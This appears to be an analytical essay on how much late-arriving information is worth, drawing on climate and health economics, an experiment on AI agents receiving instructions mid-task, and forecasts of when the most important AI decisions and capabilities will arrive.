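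Hope's figures come to about 60 billion dollars per year of delay, and those of Cooke and colleagues to about 250 billion. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) put the value of resolving the uncertainty a year earlier at only one to two billion. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because they cover different unknowns and use dollars of different years, but they differ so much that the size of any one of them is unreliable.

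The percentages may be more informative. Information that arrives a decade late keeps most of its value in both of the newer models, probably because governments keep choosing how much to emit for the rest of the century. *The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* (Mori and Shiogama, 2018) models such a sequence of choices directly, comparing a planner who knows the climate sensitivity from the start, one who never learns it, and one who acts first and adjusts later. Mori and Shiogama estimate that temperature records up to 2039 will resolve more than 60 per cent of the uncertainty about warming in the 2090s. They find that the planner who adjusts gains from what she learns even if some uncertainty always remains.

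### An experiment on AI agents

The models above use an assumed rate at which information loses value. Researchers can measure that rate in AI agents by running the same task many times and changing only when the information arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used 84 versions of tasks, each with part of the instructions missing. The missing part was the goal (such as the format of a report), an input (such as where to find the data), a constraint on the work, or some background.

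A message from a simulated user then supplied the missing part 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the way through the task, based on the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. For comparison, agents also did each task with full instructions from the start, and without ever receiving the missing part. The study tested four AI models, but used all four on only one of the three sets of tasks. The forced-timing experiment had 6,048 runs.

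Gulati and colleagues start from a simple bound. If $V(0)$ is the value of the missing information at the start and $C(t)$ is the share of work already committed by time $t$, then

$$V(t)\le V(0)\,\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr).$$

If an agent has already done 40 per cent of the work that depends on the goal, learning the goal is worth at most 60 per cent of what it was worth at the start. Gulati and colleagues expected information about the goal to lose value early because most steps depend on the goal. They expected information about an input to lose value more gradually, because fewer steps depend on the input and an agent can sometimes find the right data by exploring.

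Gulati and colleagues define the $C(t)$ in the bound as a share of the steps taken so far. By that definition, an agent whose first step depended on the goal would already have committed everything, and the goal would be worthless to it from then on. The bound makes more sense if $C(t)$ is a share of all the goal-dependent work in the task. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its work, but an agent can often undo changes to a computer file.

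The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The tool-use tasks take 6 to 20 steps, and the code repairs take up to 121.

| Missing part | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
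| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On the tool-use tasks, an agent that learns the goal 10 per cent of the way through does almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 70 per cent, learning the goal no longer helps. In one task, the user wanted a spreadsheet file, but the agents chose another format by default. When they learned the goal at the halfway point, two of the three models had to throw away several steps and start again. By 90 per cent, all three had finished in the wrong format.

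The value of inputs declines less steeply with delay, but it was smaller to begin with. Learning the input at the halfway point raises success from 0.33 to 0.36. This comparison covers only 28 model-task pairings, so the difference amounts to about one pairing.

In code repair, by contrast, an agent that learns the goal 90 per cent of the way through the task still gets about two thirds of the benefit of knowing it from the start, perhaps because it can rewrite code more easily than it can redo a chain of other actions. But a model needed only one step for some of these repairs, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes late information seem more useful than it is. In a third set of tasks, in a simulated office, agents failed so often even with full instructions that the timing of goals made no clear difference.

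The paper's abstract overstates two of these results. It states that the value of learning the goal falls to the baseline after 10 per cent of the task, but when the goal arrives at 30 per cent, success is still 0.50 against a baseline of 0.40, about a quarter of the initial benefit. It also states that any type of information received after the halfway point leaves agents worse off than never receiving it. On code repair, late goals, inputs and constraints leave agents better off. On the tool-use tasks, late goals make no difference, and late inputs look harmful at 90 per cent, but only by about two pairings out of 28.

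The numbers are therefore weak evidence that late information does harm, though Gulati and colleagues describe how it can. In one example, an agent preparing a budget report learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Agents in this position tried to convert what they had already written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors and inconsistent formatting that lowered their scores more than ignoring the rule would have.

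Good's theorem implies that an ideal agent can't expect to lose in this way, because it would convert the report only if the benefit justified the effort. A real agent may treat any message from its user as an order, and may misjudge how well it can patch its earlier work.

Gulati and colleagues also let three of the models ask for the missing information, in 300 sessions of office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude still succeeded in 11 per cent of sessions, against 3 per cent for GPT-5.2, so asking earlier and more often did not guarantee a higher success rate. All three models now have successors that may behave differently.

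### From agents and patients to institutions

Researchers cannot rerun a legislature's vote and change only the date on which it receives a report, so they can only guess how it would have voted with the same evidence a year earlier. How well these findings apply to companies and governments therefore depends on how closely their decisions resemble those in the models and the experiment.

Eckermann and Willan's way of counting patients should apply wherever an institution makes a series of similar choices. An AI company that releases a new model every few months resembles a hospital with a steady stream of patients. If a safety study takes two years, its value should exclude every release in those two years, just as a trial's value excludes patients treated before its results arrive. A single vote on a bill is different because a study loses all its value for that vote once the vote is held.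 The chance that the decision is still open when the study arrives then matters more than the number of cases left.

A regulator who may act only on strong evidence gets little from a quick study that can't supply it, so researchers need to know the regulator's standard of proof before they trade precision for speed. They also need to know whether companies may sell AI models without approval while the regulator waits. If they may, a slow study leaves the public exposed to any danger, as with the chemical. If the law requires approval first, the delay keeps a useful product off the market, as with the drug.

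The percentages from the agent experiment do not carry over to legislation, since a tenth of a twenty-step task is not comparable to a tenth of a legislative session. The idea of committed work is more useful, because the effect of late information depends on how much work already relies on the answer and how hard that work would be to redo. A finding that changes which companies a bill should cover could force its drafters to rewrite most of it, while a later finding that changes a reporting date could affect a single line.

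Institutions are also slower to respond than the agents were. The missing instruction appeared directly in an agent's conversation, so the agent could use it at the next step. Hagiwara and colleagues allow two years for restrictions to take effect but do not ask whether the regulator will read the test results. Hall and colleagues do not consider that doctors might ignore a trial. The delays in these studies are therefore probably too short for research that officials first have to notice and believe. Unlike an agent with a single task to finish, though, an institution can leave its present work unchanged when a report arrives late and use the finding in its next decision.

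## When does late information keep its value?

After a company releases an AI model, it can still withdraw it on any later day, so a report that arrives too late for the release decision may still inform a later one. The report's value then depends on what would be lost by withdrawing the model and how much harm is left to prevent.

Suppose the payoffs in the release example fall in two periods. The model is still safe with a probability of 0.8.

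| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | +4 | +6 | +10 |
| Model is not safe | −10 | −20 | −30 |

The totals are the same as before, so releasing without a report is still worth 2, and a perfect report before release is still worth 6. Now let the report arrive between the two periods, and suppose nobody notices the first period's harm until then. If the company can withdraw the model at a cost of 2, it keeps a safe model and earns 10. It withdraws an unsafe one after losing 10, which brings its total loss to 12. It can therefore expect

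$$0.8\times 10-0.2\times 12=5.6,$$

which is 3.6 more than without the report. The late report keeps three fifths of its value. Of the missing 2.4, the harm already done accounts for 2 and the cost of withdrawal for 0.4.

The company could also hold the model back for the first period and decide once it has the report. It would then earn 6 from a safe model and nothing from an unsafe one, for an expected value of 4.8. If release is irrevocable, waiting is much better than releasing immediately, which is worth 2. If the company can withdraw the model, releasing first and correcting later is better than waiting, because it is worth 5.6.

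If withdrawing the model costs $c$, releasing first is worth $6-0.2c$, which is more than waiting is worth when $c$ is below 6. When $c$ is between 6 and 20, a report that arrives after release still has some value, but the company would have done better to wait for it. Above 20, the company would leave even a model it knew to be unsafe on the market, so the late report is worth nothing.

### Quasi-option value

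Economists studied irrevocable decisions about land in the 1970s. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and pick the plan with the higher total. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The method omits the value of what she could learn by postponing an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who made a similar argument the same year, called this quasi-option value.

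Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates this from a simpler benefit of waiting by comparing three decision-makers. The first thinks she must act now or never ($V^n$). The second knows that she can postpone the decision but expects to learn nothing in the meantime ($V^p$). The third expects to learn the facts before she has to decide again ($V^l$). If 1 stands for releasing now and 0 for holding back now, an irrevocable release has these values:

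| | Release now (1) | Hold back now (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Now or never, $V^n$ | 2 | 0 |
| Can postpone, learns nothing, $V^p$ | 2 | 0.8 |
| Can postpone and learns, $V^l$ | 2 | 4.8 |

The left column never changes, because after an irrevocable release there is nothing left to decide. The 0.8 is the value of releasing in the second period without a report, $0.8\times 6-0.2\times 20$. The quasi-option value is

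$$V^l(0)-V^p(0)=4.8-0.8=4.0,$$

and the bare option to release later, which Traeger calls the simple option value, is worth $V^p(0)-V^n(0)=0.8$. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting, here 2, exceeds the sum of the two option values, here 4.8. The company should therefore wait.

Waiting costs the company the first period's expected earnings of 1.2 but gives it information worth 4.0. If a safe model earned 8 in the first period instead of 4, waiting would cost 4.4, so the company should release immediately even though it could never take the model back.

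Quasi-option value differs from the value of the report in the decision as a whole, though the two are easily confused, as Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). The report is worth 4.0 to a company that will wait in any case. It is worth only 2.8 to a company that is still free to choose, because without the report that company would release now, which is worth 2, rather than wait, which is worth 0.8.

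The investment theorists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck call this smaller figure "option value". Traeger shows that it equals quasi-option value only in special cases, although Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two are equivalent. Either measure gives the right answer about whether to wait, if the decision-maker applies the rule that goes with that measure. But anyone asking what a study is worth has to specify which measure they mean.

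### When only use reveals the harm

In the example, the report arrives after one period whether or not the company releases. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm becomes known only if people use the technology.

The distinction explains a disagreement about how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence of danger emerges over time regardless of how widely people use AI, and that some sectors may be unable to switch back to older technology once that evidence appears. They conclude that adoption should be gradual. It should often be even slower if AI improves quickly, because in their model the possible damage grows with AI's capability.

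Gans reaches a different conclusion for learning by doing. Suppose AI brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if it is harmful, damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. Without any learning, adoption pays if the probability of harm is below $b/d$. If use reveals the harm and society can then stop, full adoption pays up to a probability of

$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his derivation gives a plus.) If the damage is three times the benefit and $\delta$ is 0.9, the limit rises from 33 per cent to 49 per cent. If society cannot stop, the prospect of learning pulls people towards the middle. An optimist should adopt more slowly than she otherwise would, and a moderate pessimist should adopt a little in order to find out.

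If only use could reveal the flaw in the release example, holding the model back would be worth 0.8 instead of 4.8, because the company would learn nothing by waiting. Suppose a full release is irrevocable, but the company can first try the model on a tenth of its users and withdraw it from them for a tenth of the cost. This plan is worth 4.9 if the trial is certain to reveal a flaw. But in Gans's model, the chance of detecting harm is proportional to the scale of use. The trial would then miss nine flaws in ten, and the plan would be worth only 1.3, less than releasing to everyone at once. A small release is therefore a good substitute for a report only if use by a small number of people is enough to reveal the danger.

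### The critical period

Failing to act can also have irreversible effects. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a polluted lake where an authority can build a treatment plant this year or later. Nutrients from sewage stay in the algae and sediment long after the discharges stop, and other fish may replace the trout. After enough delay, a plant would no longer restore enough of what people valued to be worth its cost.

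Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if acting later could never be worthwhile once the authority has failed to act in it. Their main example has three periods, and the lake can withstand one period of unchecked pollution but not two. If the authority does nothing in the first period, the second becomes critical. If it does nothing in the second either, anything it learns afterwards is useless to it, because no finding would make the plant worth building. If it builds the plant in the second period, later findings keep their value, because it could resume the discharges if the lake turned out to be robust or if people turned out to care little about the trout. The prospect of learning more therefore strengthens the case for acting in the critical period.

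The irreversibility that matters here is economic. A steel mill on the shore could one day become a bowling alley, but the decision to allow the mill is still irreversible if nobody expects the conversion ever to be profitable. The decision counts as irreversible even if the conversion later turns out to be profitable.

The argument loses its force when the irreversible damage begins only after a further lag. The authority can still use what it learns in the meantime, so the prospect of learning may favour either acting now or waiting. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information is usually worth more to an authority that has acted, but they leave the question to case studies. Acting can also commit money permanently. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners cannot easily convert to other uses, and the same may be true of a treatment plant.

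The release example also has a critical period if withdrawal becomes harder as customers build products on the model. Suppose the second period lasts four quarters, an unsafe model does 5 units of harm per quarter, and the cost of withdrawal starts at 2 units and doubles every quarter.

| Report arrives at the start of | Harm still to come | Cost of withdrawal | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
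| First quarter | 20 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Second quarter | 15 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter | 10 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Fourth quarter | 5 | 16 | 0 |

If a company still has an unsafe model on the market after the third quarter, it will never find withdrawing the model worthwhile. The last point at which the report can change that decision therefore comes well after the release, but the report has lost most of its value by then.

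In practice, the company may not know when its critical period will come. Fisher and Hanemann describe the same problem with a lake that is certain to suffer irreversible damage at some unknown point. The end of the critical period is then an uncertain deadline, which researchers can account for with the survival probability $S(L)$.

A report that misses the critical period for one model may still help with its successor. In Gan's model of AI development, safety knowledge keeps a fraction $e^{-d\Delta F}$ of its value when capability rises by $\Delta F$. If $d$ is $\ln 2$, half the value remains after each one-unit rise in capability. Knowledge gained earlier protects more future models, but it has lost more of its value by the time it is applied to any given one. If stronger models also make safety research more productive, learning later can be better.

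### What a late report needs

In the two-period example, the value of a perfect report that arrives after release is

$$0.2\times q\times(h-c),$$

where 0.2 is the probability that the model is unsafe, $q$ is the chance that the company acts on bad news, $h$ is the harm still to come and $c$ is the cost of withdrawal. With $q=1$, $h=20$ and $c=2$, this gives the 3.6 from before.

$q$ is high only when someone with the authority to reopen the choice is also watching for the result. A safety team may follow the research closely but have no power to withdraw a model, while the executives who have that power may have moved on to the next one. Review clauses in laws address both problems by naming in advance the body that will review the choice and the date of the review.

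Late information also keeps its value only if most of the harm is still to come when it arrives. If an unsafe model did 25 of its 30 units of harm in the first period, a late report would be worth only 0.6. A model that thieves can copy on release day is closer to this case than one that slowly makes students worse at writing.

Finally, the decision maker must be able to bear the cost of reversing the decision. Health economists have studied this cost most closely. *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (Eckermann and Willan, 2007) compares three strategies for a promising new treatment: adopt it without more evidence, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. (HTA is health technology assessment, which informs decisions about which treatments to fund.) In the release example, the corresponding values are 2, 5.6 and 4.8.

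*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) gives two reasons why reversal costs make a trial after adoption less valuable. The decision-maker gains less from each reversal, and reversing is worthwhile less often. With the perfect report, only the first effect occurs, because the company withdraws every unsafe model at any reversal cost below 20.

The second effect appears with less reliable tests. Suppose the test results arrive after the first period. The test that is right nine times in ten would be worth 3.1 if withdrawal were free and 2.6 if it cost 2. The test that is right six times in ten would be worth 0.5 if withdrawal were free but nothing if it cost 2, because even after a fail, the model is more likely safe than not, so the company would keep it on the market. A small reversal cost can therefore eliminate the value of weak evidence while only slightly reducing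 the value of strong evidence. This favours slower, more careful studies once a model is in use, as long as most of the harm has yet to happen.

### Habit, sunk costs and vested interests

The cost of 2 in the example stands for everything that makes withdrawal unattractive, and much of that is not financial. Doctors' use of tight glucose control (keeping patients' blood sugar within a narrow range) shows how strong habit can be. A first trial suggested that it helped patients in intensive care, but a later, larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, showed that it was harmful. *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined what intensive care units did after each result. According to a summary by the American College of Physicians (ACP, 2015), the share of patients under tight control rose by 1.7 per cent a quarter after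 the first trial and did not change after the second.

Cases of dangerously low blood sugar fell by 22 per cent in the first quarter after NICE-SUGAR, so doctors may have become more careful, but they went on using the treatment. The late information changed little, even though the decision was revisable by the usual standards. Stopping the treatment required no new equipment, and the evidence against it came from a large trial in a leading field of medicine.

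Businesses often describe a staged investment as a real option, meaning a right to expand or abandon a project that they can value much as traders value a financial option. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, uses this approach to ask whether a firm should deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Tewari warns that not every sequence of choices is a real option. The firm needs a credible right to choose again, a limit on its losses and a later decision that it will actually make. He advises firms to settle in advance which observation would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end it. (Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies, and his figures are illustrations, not estimates.)

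*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) explains why firms fail to abandon projects. Unlike a financial option, a project usually has no expiry date or market price, and nobody can prove that it would still fail with more time and money. Executives who oversee many projects may be willing to drop one, but its managers have staked their careers on it. Money already spent makes everyone more reluctant to stop, even though it is gone either way. At one technology firm, managers kept a "death row" of projects that survived even though the firm had formally decided to end them.

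A company with an unsafe model on the market could fall into the same trap. A report can show that the model is unsafe today, but it can hardly show that no future patch will fix it, so the company can always argue for trying one more. Adner and Levinthal suggest narrow goals, milestones and strict deadlines, which a company would have to set before it knows the result. They admit that a firm that abandons projects on schedule will also lose some discoveries it did not foresee. Similarly, a safety rule with a strict deadline could make a company withdraw a model that a patch would soon have fixed.

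A reversal often protects people other than those who would pay for it. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that companies bear only part of the damage their technology does, and that AI disinformation could harm democracy while earning money for social media platforms. In the release example, a company that pays the full withdrawal cost of 2 but bears a tenth or less of the remaining harm of 20 has no financial reason to withdraw, even before counting its sales. Its customers may also resist. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

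Some of these costs depend on how an organisation designs its systems. Tewari's model includes the share of later AI progress that a firm can capture without paying for a new installation. In one example, deploying now loses money and a pilot is best if that share is a fifth, but deploying now is best if it is four fifths. A firm that can easily replace one model with another could also drop an unsafe model more cheaply, so the same design would make late safety findings more useful.

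Whether a company should release first and correct later depends partly on $q$, again the chance that it acts on bad news. Releasing first is worth $2+3.6q$. If the company would certainly heed a bad report before release, waiting is worth 4.8, so it should release first only if its record of withdrawing products suggests that $q$ is above 78 per cent. But if it would ignore bad news just as often before release as after, waiting is worth only $0.8+4q$, which is always less than releasing first. Waiting is therefore better in this example only if people find it easier to hold a model back than to withdraw it.

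## When will the most important AI decisions be made?

AI timelines describe what AI will be able to do by a given date, not when people will have to make decisions about it. Suppose AI becomes able to do all the research at a leading AI company in 2030. By then, the company will already have chosen how to train the system, and legislatures will have passed rules for it or failed to. Soon afterwards, someone will have to decide how far to trust it to design its successor. Ten years later, people may still be deciding what to use it for and who should control it.

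Some forecasts also assume the outcome of an important decision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", forecasts that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows its development by much. Whether to slow it is one of the largest choices available, and that choice can delay the milestone only if it is made beforehand. A researcher who treated the milestone as her deadline would finish too late to inform this choice, and would also dismiss every decision that comes after the milestone.

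### Decision importance and leverage

In 2026 Trevor Levin proposed in the newsletter Multiplier that people should forecast the most important AI decisions directly. His figures for decision importance, the share of AI's long-run effects that depends on choices made in a given period, come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Levin multiplies each period's share by leverage, which is how much one actor's effort can change outcomes if the important choices fall in that period, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

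| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Importance adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3, so the first period gets 45/103.3, or 44 per cent.

Greenblatt expects the capabilities to arrive well before most of the important decisions. According to Levin, Greenblatt sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. If the importance of decisions is spread evenly within each period, half of it will still lie ahead at the end of 2034, nearly four years after March 2031.

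Levin uses two of Greenblatt's arguments to explain why early periods offer more leverage. First, work aimed at early decisions is more neglected, because if powerful AI takes longer to arrive, many more people, including world leaders, will have started working on the problem. Second, early work is easier to target, because any powerful AI built before 2029 will probably come from today's leading companies and techniques. Researchers preparing for the late 2030s have to guess who will be building AI and how, so their work may be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

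Levin's example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make her 40 per cent more effective in each later year until 2036. If she assumes that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, she can work for seven years without the degree or for five years at 1.4 times the effect, so the two options are equal. If she weights her work by decision importance, she scores 63 points with the degree and 60 without it, because the degree helps her in the two periods that matter more. After the adjustment for leverage, she scores 61 with the degree and 87 without it.

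### Research begun in January 2027

The same figures can replace the constant hazard in the earlier formula for the value lost to delay. Suppose a study starts in January 2027 and people act on its results at once. Results that arrive in January 2030 come too late for all decisions before 2029 and for a quarter of the share for 2029–2032. They precede about 79 per cent of decision importance, but only about 50 per cent after the adjustment for leverage. For results in January 2033, the figures are 60 per cent and about 32 per cent. The 2033 figures also apply to a three-year study if officials take another three years to act on its results.

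The adjustment also reverses the ranking of the two studies compared earlier, a quick one worth 6 that takes six months and a better one worth 10 that takes three years. Weighted by decision importance alone, the quick study keeps a value of 5.8 and the better one 7.9. With Levin's leverage figures, the quick study keeps 5.3 and the better one 5.0. The quick study leads only if leverage before 2029 is above about 2.5, and Levin's figure of 3 is only slightly higher than that.

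These inputs are very uncertain. Greenblatt endorsed "something like" the four shares in conversation. Levin adapted his leverage figures from the median answers that staff at the funder Coefficient Giving gave to a somewhat different question in 2024, and he says his figures may be totally wrong. The table keeps Greenblatt's shares but uses other leverage figures, and shows how much is still to come when the results arrive.

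| Leverage before 2029, in 2029–2036 and after 2036 | Results in January 2030 | Results in January 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 79% | 60% |
| 2, 1, 1/2 | 62% | 42% |
| 3, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 50% | 32% |
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 37% | 22% |
| 1/3, 1, 3 | 93% | 82% |

The estimates also depend on the assumption that each share is spread evenly over its period. If all the important choices of 2029–2032 fell in 2029, results arriving in January 2030 would precede only 60 per cent of decision importance, or 32 per cent after Levin's adjustment. If they all fell after 2029, the results would precede 85 per cent, or 56 per cent after the adjustment.

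Another problem with Levin's method is that his leverage figures describe worlds in which powerful AI arrives early, but he applies them to decisions that are made early. A decision in 2031 might be made in a world where AI took over AI research in 2028, or in one where that is still years away, and one person's effort could matter much more in one of these worlds than in the other.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

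The strongest recent evidence that the most important decisions will be made early comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

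Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which simplifies METR's finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central measurement is a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When all developers' models are included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are, and METR does not choose between these explanations.

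Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers, though much of what it redacted had several plausible interpretations anyway.

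New techniques can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rise two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result than this suggests, because companies were already releasing them in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period.

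Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in its October safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), although AI was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. Then in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

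The two statements need not conflict. AI could be doing a lot of the work while the rate of progress stays the same, for instance if each improvement takes more effort than the last. Google may also be behind Anthropic in this respect, which would fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined. Either way, one company's acceleration is weak evidence about the whole industry, though a single company that is far enough ahead could make the important decisions come sooner for everyone.

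Outside checks also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July but appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. It agrees with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later reviews may have less evidence to use, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

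### Forecasts that move faster than research

METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now think it likely that the "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI and fire its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

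They reached this forecast in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027. Most of these methods use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, so an error in either would affect several of them at once, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The forecasters published quickly and warn of possible mistakes in the modelling, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

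AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, and the large revision came three months later.

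Their checks on past predictions have also been mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they raised this to about 75 per cent in July. But the November estimate of AI's own contribution is five months ahead of the scenario. A researcher who chose a three-year project in December 2025 because timelines had lengthened would have had good reason to reconsider within a year.

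In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's findings moved many people towards shorter timelines. He thinks they suggest that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could choose to stop.

The case for longer timelines predates this evidence. In 2025 Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about twenty years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30 per cent chance that it happens within ten. He estimated that the world's wages for such work total roughly 20 trillion dollars a year. The chipmaker Nvidia's annual revenue would reach that sum in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its past percentage rate, but he expected its growth to slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after 2000. He also doubted that AI could speed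 up its own development much without far more computing power and real-world data.

METR's finding counts against part of Erdil's view. He did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy, but a substantial acceleration seems to have come first at Anthropic. Still, a doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration he gave about a 10 per cent chance, and a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration before it reaches that level. Some others who doubted near dates did not share his long timelines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also written before METR's assessment, gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6 per cent chance.

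Greenblatt's median for decision importance is nearly four years after his median for automated research. If that gap stayed the same, automation in late 2027 would move the middle of decision importance to the second half of 2031, and a three-year study begun in January 2027 would still arrive before then. But the gap could well shrink if faster AI progress also forces people to decide faster. Suppose 35 per cent of decision importance fell before 2029, and 30, 15 and 20 per cent fell in the next three periods. Results in January 2030 would precede about 58 per cent of it, or 28 per cent after Levin's adjustment. Someone who agrees with Erdil might prefer 5, 15, 20 and 60 per cent, which would raise the figures to 91 and 73 per cent.

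### Do early decisions offer more leverage?

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute the idea that effort matters most if AI arrives soon. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They accept that the 2027 world is the most neglected and the most dangerous. But in the later worlds, people working on AI safety have more time to raise money, train researchers and improve their understanding, and they may be able to use human-level AI to help.

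Their main addition is the value of the future if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Greenblatt's two arguments leave out. Call this value $v$, where 1 means that a nearly ideal future is certain, and let $p$ be the probability of avoiding a takeover. Raising $p$ by $\Delta p$ brings a gain of $\Delta p\times v$, so preventing a takeover is worth less in worlds where the future would go badly for other reasons. Each author estimated $v$ by multiplying the probabilities that humanity avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that those values survive reflection and bargaining with others.

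| AI research fully automated by | Taylor's estimate of $v$ | MacAskill's estimate of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

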